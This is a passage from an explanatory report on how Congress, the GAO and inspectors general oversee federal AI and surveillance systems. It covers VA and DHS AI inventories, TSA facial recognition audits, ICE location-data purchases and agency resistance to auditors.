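Hearings can also follow up on earlier recommendations to an agency. On September 15, 2025, the House Veterans' Affairs subcommittee on technology heard from GAO's Carol Harris about AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In her statement, *Veterans Affairs*, Harris (2025) reported that VA's listed AI uses had grown from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024. VA had not yet carried out 26 GAO recommendations on managing its information technology and another on its AI inventory.

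Most of the 26 recommendations concerned older problems, such as health records, software licenses and cybersecurity, rather than AI oversight, but they matter for AI because VA will run much of it on the same systems. GAO made the inventory recommendation in December 2023. VA had published a list, but some entries had missing or incorrect information, and GAO was still waiting for a fix 21 months later.

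GAO had already published all of this in its reports, so the hearing disclosed little new. It was useful because it put an old, specific failure in front of the members who oversee VA. It may also have helped make VA's next inventory unusually complete. But the White House budget office required the same entries from every agency, and GAO had been pressing VA for nearly two years, so it is hard to give the hearing much credit for that.

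### When the minority has no gavel

Minority members can hold their own event, often called a forum, a roundtable or a shadow hearing. They can't compel witnesses to appear, and agency officials usually stay away. The witnesses tend to be former employees, outside experts and people the program has harmed. They can be the most useful witnesses on a failing system because they may know things that an agency's prepared testimony would leave out. Democrats held one such hearing in July 2026 on the technology used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is covered in the section on ICE's facial recognition app.

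A forum mainly yields disclosure, in the form of a public account, some press coverage and names that an inspector general or a lawyer can follow up. It can't obtain the contract or the error rates if the agency withholds them. A good forum therefore collects evidence that others can check, such as dated notices and screenshots.

In an official hearing, the minority sometimes has the better option of moving for a subpoena and hoping that a few majority members agree. In July 2025, a Democrat on a House Oversight subcommittee moved to subpoena the Epstein files, which Senate Democrats would soon request by letter, and three Republicans voted in favor. The Justice Department began sending the House documents on August 22, two days after the senators reported that they had received none. Much of what the House received was already public, so someone still has to check what a successful subpoena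 produces.

### Signs that a hearing is failing

Documents are the first thing to look for. If the agency's witness offered to send figures on ClaimSort and a month later the committee has neither the figures nor a date for them, the witness probably made the offer to end the exchange. A chair who still wants the records will narrow the request and then issue a subpoena. If the chair does neither, the agency can reasonably conclude that the committee is no longer pursuing the records.

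Unanswered questions for the record are also a warning sign, as are answers that repeat the opening statement. Members can make evasion easier to spot by asking questions that call for a number or a yes or no, and by publishing the questions immediately. Until the questions are public, outsiders may not know which ones the agency has skipped.

The last sign is that the committee has no bill. In Feinstein's theory, agencies take hearings seriously because Congress might legislate if they don't change, so they have less to fear from a committee with no proposal. The proposal could be a limit on funding or a requirement that the agency report ClaimSort's reversal rate every quarter, rather than a whole new statute. If a law already requires the change, as in the tire case, the committee may not need a bill, but it does need to call the agency back after the deadline.

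## Audits by the Government Accountability Office

A GAO audit can take a year and a half, far longer than it takes to prepare a hearing. The extra time lets auditors read the agency's contracts and test results and interview the staff who run a system. They then follow up publicly on each recommendation for years. The requester receives a documented account of the problem and a list of recommended fixes, which GAO cannot enforce itself.

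### From request to report

GAO spends at least 95 percent of its resources on work that Congress requests or mandates, according to *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Williams Brown, 2026). Mandates, which are instructions to GAO in a law or in a committee's report on a bill, get the highest priority and make up about half of its ongoing work. Requests from committee leaders come next. GAO counts ranking members as leaders, so the minority can often get an audit when it can't get a hearing. Other members usually wait longer, and do better to have a committee leader sign the request. GAO can also start an audit itself, as it did for its 2025 count of AI requirements.

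GAO's April 2026 review of AI purchases followed the usual steps. GAO began the work in October 2024 at the request of Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, and Thom Tillis, the Republican chair of a Judiciary subcommittee on intellectual property. The auditors chose 13 purchases at four agencies, using public inventories, news reports and a classified list of more than 200 AI activities at the Pentagon. They read the contracts, interviewed the officials responsible, and compared what they learned with OMB's memo on buying AI, which came out six months into the work.

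GAO sends the agency a draft before publishing and includes the agency's comments in the final report. The agency then has 180 days to tell Congress what it is doing about each recommendation. GAO tracks each recommendation and posts its status online until closing it as implemented or not implemented.

GAO recommended that each of the four agencies in the review (the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, VA and the General Services Administration) require officials to collect lessons learned from AI purchases so that other agencies can use them. All four accepted. The recommendation is a small request compared with the problems GAO found, such as FEMA's inability to require testing. The acceptances are promises, the second level of effect, and they were easy to make because GAO didn't ask any agency to renegotiate a contract or test a system.

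### What GAO can demand to see

Federal law requires agencies to give GAO the information it needs about their work and lets GAO inspect their records. GAO can also subpoena a contractor for records that a law or contract entitles it to see, which matters when a vendor holds the test results for an AI system. But it can't subpoena an agency. If an agency refuses to hand over a record, the law provides a slow escalation:

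- GAO's head, the comptroller general, writes to the head of the agency, who has 20 days to produce the record or explain the refusal.
- The comptroller general can then report the refusal to the president, OMB, the attorney general and Congress.
- After another 20 days, the comptroller general can sue in federal court in Washington.

The president or OMB's director can block a GAO suit for a record by certifying that FOIA's exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement would cover the record and that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. GAO also can't sue for records about activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

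GAO once sued a vice president for records and lost. In 2001, two House Democrats asked it to find out whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force had met, and Cheney refused to release the records. David Walker, then the comptroller general, sued in February 2002. A federal judge dismissed the case, *Walker v. Cheney*, that December. The judge held that Walker had no personal stake in the dispute, and that Congress, whose interest was at issue, had neither subpoenaed the records nor authorized the suit. GAO did not appeal.

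Congress passed a law in 2017 confirming that GAO may sue for records. The law probably helps, but the judge's objection rested on the Constitution, and an agency could raise it again. A committee subpoena for the same records would partly answer that objection. GAO's legal position is therefore stronger when the majority party supports an audit than when only a ranking member requested it.

### What became of the recommendations

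GAO publishes status notes, so anyone can check what an audit led to. Four audits directly about AI differ widely in their records. GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020) examined the cameras that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses to identify travelers. A June 2023 audit, whose open recommendations appear in GAO's *Information Management*, found that the Pentagon needed department-wide guidance on buying AI. In the December 2023 audit that faulted VA's inventory, GAO covered 23 civilian agencies and made 35 recommendations. In February 2024, GAO reported on AI that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used for cybersecurity.

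| Audit | Recommendations | Implemented | Time to close | Furthest level of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition at CBP, 2020 | 5 | 4 | 6 to 27 months | Changed practice |
| Pentagon AI buying, 2023 | 4 | 3 still open in July 2026 | Over 3 years so far | Promise, for the 3 open ones |
| AI rules at civilian agencies, 2023 | 35 | 4 by July 2025 | About 7 months | Promise |
| AI for cybersecurity at DHS, 2024 | 8 | 8 | 7 to 11 months | Changed practice, in part |

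The December 2023 audit was the broadest, and it achieved the least. Twenty agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned AI uses, but only five had supplied complete and accurate information for every use. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. Of the 35 recommendations, agencies had implemented four by July 2025, according to GAO, and none of the four shows an agency changing how it runs an AI system:

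- OMB was to publish a roadmap for its AI policy. It disagreed, and pointed to an executive order that President Biden had issued in October 2023, before the audit came out. GAO accepted the order as meeting the recommendation in July 2024. President Trump rescinded it six months later.
- The Office of Personnel Management was to list the government's job rotation programs. It had already collected the list when GAO reported, and it published the list in February 2024.
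- The same office was to recommend ways of using those programs to spread AI expertise. It did so in the same memo.
- The Transportation Department was to review its authority over AI applications and send OMB a plan, which it did in April 2024.

GAO had closed none of the 25 more important recommendations by July 2025, although most of the agencies had agreed with them. In 15 of these, GAO asked agencies to fix their inventories. In the other 10, it asked for a plan to either bring each AI application into line with a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI or retire it. Eight agencies had given GAO completion dates between September 2024 and January 2025, and all eight missed them.

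Part of the trouble was that the rules kept changing. The Treasury told GAO it was waiting for OMB's next reporting instructions, while the Transportation Department sent in an inventory that followed the previous year's instructions. One recommendation went to the U.S. Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration has since dismantled. GAO had the same problem with its own review of compliance with President Biden's AI order, which it published in September 2024, four months before President Trump revoked the order.

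The CBP audit had better results. Within seven months, CBP had put up a website showing where it uses facial recognition and how travelers can opt out, and had set up automatic reports on the system's performance. New signs and a plan for auditing airlines took until December 2022. Before GAO's report, CBP had audited only one of its more than 20 airline partners. It then carried out assessments at five locations in fiscal year 2021 and four in 2022. CBP's practice did change, although the evidence comes from its own documents. At four assessments a year, the agency would need at least five years to reach every partner.

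Customs and Border Protection (CBP) avoided the fifth recommendation. GAO had found that CBP's facial recognition system missed its goal of photographing 97 percent of departing travelers. CBP agreed to meet the goal, but then decided that it couldn't make airlines photograph everyone and deleted the goal from its requirements. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. None of the five recommendations addressed whether CBP should scan faces at all, so they could at most lead to a better-run program with clearer notices.

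For the cybersecurity audit, GAO compared one DHS tool with 11 practices from its 2021 accountability framework, a set of questions about an AI system's governance, data, performance and monitoring. The tool detects personal information in reports of cyber threats so that staff don't share it needlessly. DHS followed four practices fully and five to varying degrees. It had not documented where the tool's data came from or assessed whether the data were reliable. By January 2025 GAO had closed all eight of its recommendations. Most closures rest on a new document, such as a statement of who is responsible for what, but the operation itself also changed, because analysts now have a dashboard that tracks detections and false alarms.

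The Pentagon has made little progress on the audit's recommendations. The Army, Navy and Air Force agreed to write guidance on buying AI after the Defense Department issued its own. In July 2026 all three gave a target of January 2027, three and a half years after the report. In the meantime, the Pentagon signed its agreements with four leading AI companies.

These records look poor beside GAO's overall rate, but agencies had had only 19 months to act on the December 2023 audit at the last count. GAO reported in a July 2026 letter to DHS that agencies had implemented 77 percent of the recommendations it had made several years earlier, and DHS 86 percent. CBP's four out of five is in line with those figures. Technology does not seem to be the obstacle, since agencies had implemented about 84 percent of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations that GAO has made since 2010, according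 to Williams Brown. Recommendations seem to close faster when one office can carry them out by itself, though four audits are too few to be sure.

### The limits of checking an inventory

Much of GAO's AI work checks whether agencies publish the AI inventories that the law requires, and it has found gaps. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024. It published its first in March 2026, shortly before GAO's report on the failure, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The agency has since agreed with GAO that it needs written procedures. At the IRS, GAO found 126 active AI uses in June 2025. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or research and development projects, so the public inventory would have included fewer than half. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to check the quality of its inventory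 entries.

DHS's 2023 AI inventory listed 67 uses, and the next one listed 158 active uses, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. GAO may have contributed to the increase, because DHS created a new review process for inventory entries in October 2024 in response to GAO's cybersecurity audit. But OMB was also demanding more detail from every agency at the time.

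In February 2026 GAO found that DHS's January AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The finding covered only whether the information was there, and the entry for Mobile Fortify, the facial recognition app that immigration agents use, shows how limited such a finding can be. In the version updated in June, DHS confirms that the app is in use and high-impact. It explains that the app sends faces, fingerprints and photos of identity documents to matching systems run by CBP, and that ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the models behind them. Asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, DHS answered, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry gives no results from that monitoring and no error rate.

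An auditor checking for completeness would accept that answer because it fills the field. An entry for the fictional ClaimSort program could pass the same check even if it omitted the fact that staff reverse a fifth of the program's payment freezes.

Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the public can't judge the risks of specific systems from such entries. They also contend that DHS and ICE fall short of even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. That need not contradict GAO, because an inventory can contain the required information in January and still be badly kept afterward. OMB's deadline for the safeguards on high-impact AI was April 3, and DHS posted its updated inventory months late. FedScoop found that the update removed one high-impact label without a justification.

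DHS had also made heavy use of its power to exempt presumed high-impact uses from the safeguards, according to FedScoop's account of the January inventory. One exempted use is ELITE, which extracts addresses from records such as warrants to help immigration officers locate people. DHS justifies the exemption by saying that officers review each lead before acting. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defense a fallacy. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the administration. GAO could help settle the dispute by sampling the leads and counting how often officers reject one. If they almost never do, the software is effectively making the decision.

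Safeguards on paper are also easy to suspend. DHS's updated AI directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the ban on prohibited uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026).

GAO can examine more than an inventory, as it did when it visited airports, seaports and land crossings and reviewed CBP's test results. Whether it does so depends largely on the request. Auditors can answer "Does the department's inventory meet OMB's requirements?" from a spreadsheet, but they must examine cases to answer "How often does ClaimSort freeze a valid claim, and how does the department know?" The second audit will take longer, and the department has more reason to resist it.

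### Resistance since 2025

GAO's weak power to sue mattered less while most agencies cooperated, but since 2025 a growing number have refused. NOTUS reported that at a staff meeting in May 2026, GAO's leaders described "significant access issues" and singled out OMB, the Small Business Administration, and the Departments of Housing and Urban Development, Commerce and Education. When GAO examined whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could still do its job after mass firings, the bureau withheld cooperation for much of 2025, so the auditors had to work from court filings, official notices and press releases.

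OMB's refusals to cooperate with GAO do the most damage to AI oversight, because OMB writes the rules that agencies must follow and collects their inventories. The law also lets its director block GAO from suing for records. Gene Dodaro, then the comptroller general, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that OMB no longer held the meetings it used to have with GAO. The White House science office also declined to meet the GAO auditors who counted AI requirements, although it sent written comments. It had earlier rejected the one recommendation GAO made to it in the December 2023 audit, FedScoop reported.

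GAO doesn't track how many audits run into refusals, so it is hard to say how much worse access has become. Its general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that GAO was still getting what it needed for most of its work. The Small Business Administration was on the list of uncooperative agencies, yet its officials answered questions about their AI inventory. Obstruction also predates this administration. Under President Biden, the Education Department regularly delayed giving GAO information, and members of Congress had to step in. GAO's leaders have told staff to consider narrowing their requests, keep track of missed deadlines, and bring in supervisors or members of Congress when an agency fails to respond.

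GAO is also short of money and without a permanent head. Dodaro's 15-year term as comptroller general ended in late December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown was still acting in the role when she testified in April 2026. After a congressional commission recommends candidates, the president nominates a successor, whom the Senate must confirm. *GAO data reveal the decline of ordinary appropriations law* (Pasachoff, Glass and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee has voted two years in a row to cut GAO's budget significantly. Congress instead held GAO's fiscal 2026 appropriation at the previous year's level of about $812 million. Because costs rose, even the increase GAO is seeking for 2027 would leave it with 10 percent fewer staff than in 2024.

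In 2025 House appropriators also proposed requiring GAO to get Congress's approval before suing over money that an administration refuses to spend. GAO's power to bring these suits comes from the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 and is separate from its power to sue for records. But its threats to sue would carry less weight if Congress took either power away.

### The case against GAO

Some of GAO's critics want it to be more aggressive. In a paper for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Lips (2026), *Congress Should Conduct Oversight of GAO during Its Leadership Transition*, notes that more than 5,300 recommendations are open, many of them for over a decade. GAO has taken down the single file that listed them all, so outsiders must now search agency by agency. In 2024, House appropriators told GAO to run a pilot that would set timeframes for new recommendations, but 20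 months later Lips found no evidence that it had done so. GAO's estimated return on each dollar has also fallen below its ten-year average of $116, and Lips wants an outside body to check how GAO makes these estimates.

The 5,300 figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes recommendations too new for agencies to have carried out. The complaint about timeframes is stronger, since eight agencies missed their own dates after the December 2023 audit without consequence. With a fixed deadline, a committee would at least know when to call the agency back.

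Lips also recalls that GAO did not want to produce its annual report on duplicated programs until Senator Tom Coburn wrote it into law. GAO now credits that work with about $725 billion in benefits. Someone who wants a difficult audit of an AI system would therefore do better to seek a mandate, because GAO cannot leave mandated work until last.

Other critics think GAO is biased. Republican leaders accused it of a double standard after it found that President Trump had illegally withheld aid to Ukraine but that President Biden had not broken the same law by pausing work on the border wall. Pasachoff and colleagues, who have coded GAO's decisions on spending law over several administrations, reply that the charge is unfounded. GAO cleared the first Trump administration's transfer of $1.8 billion to the wall, and in June 2026 it found that the Biden administration had broken spending law when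 it set up a disinformation board at DHS.

Their data partly support the critics, though. Republicans made every congressional request for such a decision about the Biden administration, and Democrats have made every one about the second Trump administration. GAO's decisions may be neutral, but the requests increasingly come from the president's opponents, and agencies can use that as an excuse not to cooperate. An AI audit requested by a member of each party, like the April 2026 review, is harder to dismiss.

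GAO's recommendations become binding only when Congress puts them into law, which it does fairly often. The fiscal 2026 spending bills contained more than 30 provisions based on GAO's work, according to Williams Brown. Congress can also make funding conditional on GAO's certification (see the section on appropriations riders).

GAO recommended that Congress let the Treasury use the Social Security Administration's full file of deaths. The file is a record-matching database rather than AI, but agencies use it, as they use many AI systems, to decide whether to stop a payment. Congress approved a three-year trial in December 2020, the Treasury credited it with $109 million in errors caught or prevented in 2024, and Congress then made the sharing permanent. That recommendation gave an agency more data, and GAO's supporters could point to the savings. Audits that ask an agency to use a system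 less, or to explain it better, rarely come with a figure like that.

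## Reviews by inspectors general

Each large department has an inspector general (IG), whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with a staff of auditors and criminal investigators. Because IGs work inside the department, they usually have better access than GAO, which has to argue from outside when an agency refuses to show its records. But working inside also gives a hostile secretary more ways to obstruct an IG.

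### What an IG can do that GAO cannot

The Inspector General Act gives IGs a right to see all of their department's records. According to a March 2026 letter to Congress from Joseph Cuffari, the IG of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), DHS can withhold records only if Congress has passed a law that expressly limits IGs' access, or if the secretary invokes a special power over national security and similarly sensitive matters (letter attached to Peters 2026). That power also lets the secretary end a review. A secretary who uses it must give the IG written reasons, and the IG must then tell the president and Congress. The Defense Department has a similar rule, which matters for reviews of military AI.

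For about ten years, Cuffari's staff could log in to the main enforcement database of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and search it themselves. This matters because auditors who receive only an extract can't easily tell what the agency left out.

IGs can also investigate crimes. If a caseworker used ClaimSort, the fictional program that freezes disability payments, to punish an ex-spouse, the department's IG could build a criminal case, while GAO would have to pass the allegation on. An IG who finds a particularly serious or flagrant problem must report it immediately to the head of the department, who has seven days to forward the report to Congress.

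After an ordinary review, the department must send the IG a management decision, a formal reply stating whether it agrees and what it will do. At DHS the deadline is 90 days, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. That is half the time agencies get to report to Congress on GAO's recommendations. In IG reports, a recommendation is "open" until the agency finishes carrying it out. "Unresolved" is worse, because it means the IG and the agency haven't agreed on what the agency will do.

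An IG can't order a department to do anything, and the Inspector General Act gives IGs no right to sue for withheld records. It requires them to report an unreasonable refusal to the head of the department, who may be responsible for it.

IGs mostly choose their own projects. Cuffari (2025) told senators in a letter that his office weighs requests from Congress, hotline complaints, and reports by watchdog groups. A member of Congress therefore can't count on getting a review, but an employee with a specific complaint might prompt one.

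### Facial recognition at airport checkpoints

On November 20, 2024, twelve senators asked Cuffari to investigate how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses facial recognition. The signers listed in EPIC's *Senators Call on DHS to Investigate TSA’s use of Facial Recognition* (2024) include five Republicans, among them Ted Cruz. The senators warned that the technology would soon reach hundreds of airports without an independent evaluation of its precision or an audit of its privacy safeguards, according to *Senators Say TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Is Out of Control*, from Senator Jeff Merkley's office.

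Cuffari announced an audit two months later, on January 21, 2025. He thanked the senators for their information but did not credit their letter with starting the work. The letter probably helped, since his office had circulated it to the staff who propose projects. But the audit was narrower than the request. The senators had asked about TSA's legal authority to scan faces as well as privacy, while the auditors set out to examine only whether the technology improved security and protected passengers' data.

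The audit concentrated on identity checks such as those by CAT-2, a checkpoint unit that photographs travelers and compares the pictures with those on their IDs. TSA had put CAT-2 in more than 80 airports by early 2025 and planned to reach over 400 (Government Executive, 2025). During the audit, TSA also rolled out Touchless ID, which lets members of its PreCheck program who opt in use their face as their only identification. Aviation Week's *TSA Expanding Touchless Facial Recognition To 65 Airports* and The Points Guy's *TSA PreCheck Touchless ID nationwide rollout complete* (2026) describe its growth.

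| Date | Oversight | Facial recognition at checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Senators write to the IG | A few dozen airports |
| January 2025 | IG announces the audit | CAT-2 at more than 80 airports |
| Summer 2025 | Audit under way | Touchless ID pilot begins |
| January 2026 | Audit under way | Touchless ID at 15 airports |
| April 2026 | Audit under way | Touchless ID at more than 60 airports |
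| September 2026 | IG publishes a summary | Both systems in use |

The public summary, report OIG-26-27, came out almost 22 months after the senators' letter. According to Cope and Ladun's *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (2026), it describes a "significant weakness" in how the technology protects passengers' privacy but leaves out the classified details. The fullest account of the rest is *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), a post on Bureaucracy Times, a blog openly hostile to the program.

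By that account, TSA's routine deletion of passenger data worked properly, but the company that supplies the CAT-2 units could copy images of passports and driver's licenses without TSA's knowledge while fixing faults and upgrading software. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* (Kimery, 2026) also reports this finding. TSA had no policy on this copying, kept no log of when data left the system, and couldn't confirm that the vendor deleted what it took, and nobody told the passengers. TSA accepted all three recommendations on the vendor, though one was still unresolved when the summary appeared.

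An inside reviewer is well placed to find this kind of problem. If a senator had asked TSA whether vendors copied passport images, TSA could have replied honestly that it knew of no such case.

The auditors also ran covert tests to see whether the checkpoints caught fake IDs and people the government was looking for. According to the blog, the audit produced three findings and six recommendations. TSA rejected one recommendation, and two were still unresolved. DHS has kept the results secret, so the public still can't tell how well the technology does the job that justifies it. DHS has good reason to hide which fake IDs got through. But a rough comparison with officers who check IDs by eye would reveal much less, and Congress would need it to decide whether the system is worth its cost and its risks to privacy.

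So far the audit has led to disclosure and several promises. It came too late to inform the decision that most worried the senators, whether to expand the program before anyone had checked it. It can still affect how TSA supervises the vendor, and the test will be whether the agency can produce a log of vendor access a year from now.

### The privacy board's report on the same program

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) had already examined the program. PCLOB is a small executive branch agency that checks whether counterterrorism programs respect privacy and civil liberties. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving Beth Williams as the only member and the board without the quorum it needs to act. PCLOB's *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025) therefore came out that May as a staff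 report.

The PCLOB staff asked broader questions than the IG. They concluded that facial recognition should remain voluntary for every passenger and that TSA should clearly justify its benefits, according to HSToday's *PCLOB Releases Oversight Report on TSA’s Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. They also noted that accuracy still varied between demographic groups, though it was improving. TSA had never published a single privacy assessment covering the whole program, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. DHS's chief privacy officer had never conducted the compliance review that department policy required.

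The board's staff couldn't judge how much the cameras improved security, because TSA did not count the impostors it caught or estimate how many it missed. The IG's covert tests address part of that question, but their results are secret and the public summary omits them.

The board's report also put less pressure on TSA. The IG could label a recommendation unresolved and keep asking for a reply, while a staff report from a board without a quorum mostly gave Congress and privacy groups something to cite. The staff report's advantage was that its reasoning was public, so a senator could use it to write a bill or questions for a hearing.

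### When the same failure moves to another agency

The vendor problem at TSA closely resembles an earlier one at Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS. DHS OIG (2020) reported that between August 2018 and January 2019, a subcontractor called Perceptics copied travelers' images from a facial recognition pilot to its own network without CBP's knowledge. Hackers then broke into the company's servers. They obtained 184,000 facial images, at least 19 of which ended up on the dark web, according to Roll Call's *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says*.

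CBP accepted the IG's three recommendations in 2020 but blamed the subcontractor for breaking its contract. Six years after that report, the same IG found that TSA, another DHS agency, couldn't tell when a vendor was copying identity documents. The 2020 recommendations were addressed to CBP, and evidently nobody made TSA apply them. Asking the IG to address a recommendation to DHS headquarters would be a better way to spread a lesson, because headquarters can set a rule for every agency under it.

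A more encouraging example also concerns who can get into a system, though it involves ordinary computer security rather than AI. Wilkinson (2026), in *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds*, describes an audit in which the IG found that TSA had not properly secured its most powerful accounts or consistently removed departed employees' access. TSA says that after the audit it reviewed those accounts and began checking access every month, which would be a change in practice. Monthly checks are easier to start than stopping face scans, since they require little of the agency and take no tool away from its staff. Even so, this was the fifth DHS audit of its kind, and CBP had drawn similar criticism a month earlier.

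### Bought phone location data

Immigration agencies' purchases of phone location data show how long a change can last after an IG pushes for it. The data come from a commercial database, not an AI system, but agencies can buy access as easily as they buy AI software and use it to follow large numbers of people.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Agencies reasoned that the ruling did not cover data that brokers collect from phone apps and sell to anyone. In October 2020 five Democratic senators, including Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren, asked the DHS IG to investigate CBP's purchases of such data, and the IG agreed.

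The report took almost three years. In September 2023 the IG found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had bought and used the data without following the department's privacy rules, including the requirement to complete a privacy assessment first. One CBP employee had allegedly used the data to track coworkers. The IG recommended that ICE stop using the data until it had an approved assessment, but ICE refused.

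CBP nevertheless said it would not use the data after that September, and ICE said in early 2024 that it had stopped too. The IG's report was probably not the only cause, because senators and reporters had pressed the agencies for years and ICE had rejected the recommendation that would have required a halt. But the finding that the agencies had broken their own rules must have made the purchases harder to defend.

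The halt ended in September 2025, when ICE bought access to Webloc, a Penlink tool that draws on location data from hundreds of millions of phones. By then the administration had changed and ICE's budget had grown greatly. No new law prevented the purchase. The House had passed a bill in April 2024 to require a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

The episode therefore changed practice only temporarily. Someone watching for a renewal of the earlier contracts with the broker Venntel would have missed the purchase from Penlink. A better test is whether ICE can look up a phone's past locations without a warrant.

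### The audit of AI governance at Homeland Security

In early 2025 the DHS IG reported on how the department governed its AI as a whole. DHS had appointed a chief AI officer, issued guidance and set up a task force, but it had written no plan for carrying out its AI strategy. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* describes gaps in the two offices responsible for protecting the public:

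- The Privacy Office had no formal process for deciding which privacy reviews to do or for checking that staff had finished them. Several were incomplete, including reviews of generative AI tools.
- The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties had drafted a framework for assessing the risks of AI but had not finished it, and it had no regular process for overseeing AI in use.

Auditors also found that DHS did not properly check the data in its public AI inventory. The IG attributed much of the trouble to a lack of resources and recommended that the department complete the risk framework, track its privacy reviews, and give the civil rights office enough staff and money for ongoing oversight.

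A few months after another watchdog found this weakness in the office's procedures, the privacy board's staff reported an example of it: the chief privacy officer had never reviewed TSA's facial recognition program, as the office should have.

In March 2025, less than two months after the audit, DHS announced that it was eliminating the civil rights office, which already had too few staff to oversee AI, as part of a round of job cuts. After a lawsuit, DHS said that it would keep the functions the law requires, but the office lost most of its staff.

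DHS has made more progress on documentation, with an updated AI directive and an inventory that passed GAO's check for completeness. But the White House budget office had told every agency to revise its AI policies and fill in its inventory, so it is hard to credit the IG with either change. DHS was least likely to carry out the recommendations that needed the most money and staff.

### How a department can block a review

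In 2025 the IG's staff tried to get simulated weapons or explosives past TSA screeners. They were particularly concerned that scanners might miss threats hidden in shoes, since TSA had recently let passengers keep theirs on. The audit covered physical screening, not AI, but any IG audit of facial recognition at TSA has to go through the same officials.

On September 18, 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem limited access to a key finding, labeled Top Secret, to 13 people. According to CBS News, they were three members of Congress, seven DHS employees, two of the inspector general's staff and one White House employee. TSA's leaders were not among them. The inspector general issued the final report on November 1 but couldn't discuss its substance with TSA, which had to fix the problem.

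The management decision was due by the end of January 2026. Cuffari wrote to the department in December, February and March asking for a response or for wider access to the finding, and got neither. Meanwhile, Noem testified under oath that DHS had already carried out all the recommendations. On March 4 Cuffari told TSA's acting head that his office had received no written or oral evidence of this. TSA may have taken steps the auditors didn't know about, but it's hard to see how its leaders could have knowingly fixed a weakness they weren't allowed to read about. By late March, almost five months after the report, there was still no management decision.

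Secrecy alone doesn't explain this. Roth (2016), an earlier DHS inspector general, told a Senate committee that the IG had carried out eight rounds of covert checkpoint and baggage tests since 2004. One round tested the software that marks suspicious spots on body scans, and Roth called the results "troubling and disappointing". International Airport Review's *Disturbing TSA failures* reports that after a later round, TSA publicly agreed with the IG's findings and a congressional committee got a classified briefing. The change in 2025 was in who could read the results.

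The list was also less conspicuous than the secretary's power to end a review, because Cuffari would have had to alert the president and Congress if the secretary had used that power. Cuffari had never received a notice invoking it.

A department can also cut off the data an audit depends on. Cuffari's March 2 letter lists 11 cases in which DHS denied his office access, several involving large databases used in border and immigration enforcement. In November 2025, ICE ended the IG's direct access to its enforcement database at CBP's request. TSA refused direct access to Secure Flight, the system that checks passengers against watchlists, and instead supplied extracts that the auditors couldn't verify. An auditor measuring how often a matching system flags the wrong person would need direct access, because the errors may be in records the agency leaves out.

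DHS's general counsel, James Percival, argued that the IG wanted continuous, unlimited access to every system and might go on "fishing expeditions". The department has some reason to limit standing access to sensitive databases, and the IG also faults agencies for being careless about such access. But the law Cuffari cites lets DHS refuse on only two grounds, and Percival relied on neither in his letter. He asked the IG to justify requests under a test with six variables that don't appear in the act.

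Noem had also asked Cuffari for a list of every pending matter, including criminal investigations, so that she could consider ending some of them. She left office that month. The facial recognition summary still came out six months later, but the conflict makes it harder to know what the auditors were able to check.

### The removals of January 2025

Four days into President Trump's second term, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. They included the IGs of the Defense Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs the WISeR pilot. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons before removing an IG. The White House had given neither.

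Eight of the dismissed IGs sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the removals had broken the law, but declined to reinstate the IGs. She reasoned that the president could send Congress the required notice, wait 30 days and remove them again. The notice rule remains in force, but under this ruling a president can ignore it with little consequence.

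The offices stayed open, and their career auditors kept working under acting heads. But an acting IG may hesitate to review a program the White House cares about, and an IG who has seen 17 colleagues dismissed has reason to hesitate too. This effect is hard to measure because reviews that are never started leave no record.

Trump first appointed Cuffari and kept him when he dismissed other inspectors general, as Slashdot noted when the TSA audit began. Critics doubted that Cuffari would be independent and pointed to accusations that he had withheld critical reports, according to Biometric Update's *New TSA facial recognition audit faces skepticism*. A year later, he was accusing the department of systematic obstruction. His earlier record is a reason to read his office's reports carefully, but the administration would find it hard to dismiss him as a political opponent because the president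 chose to keep him.

### Asking an IG for a review

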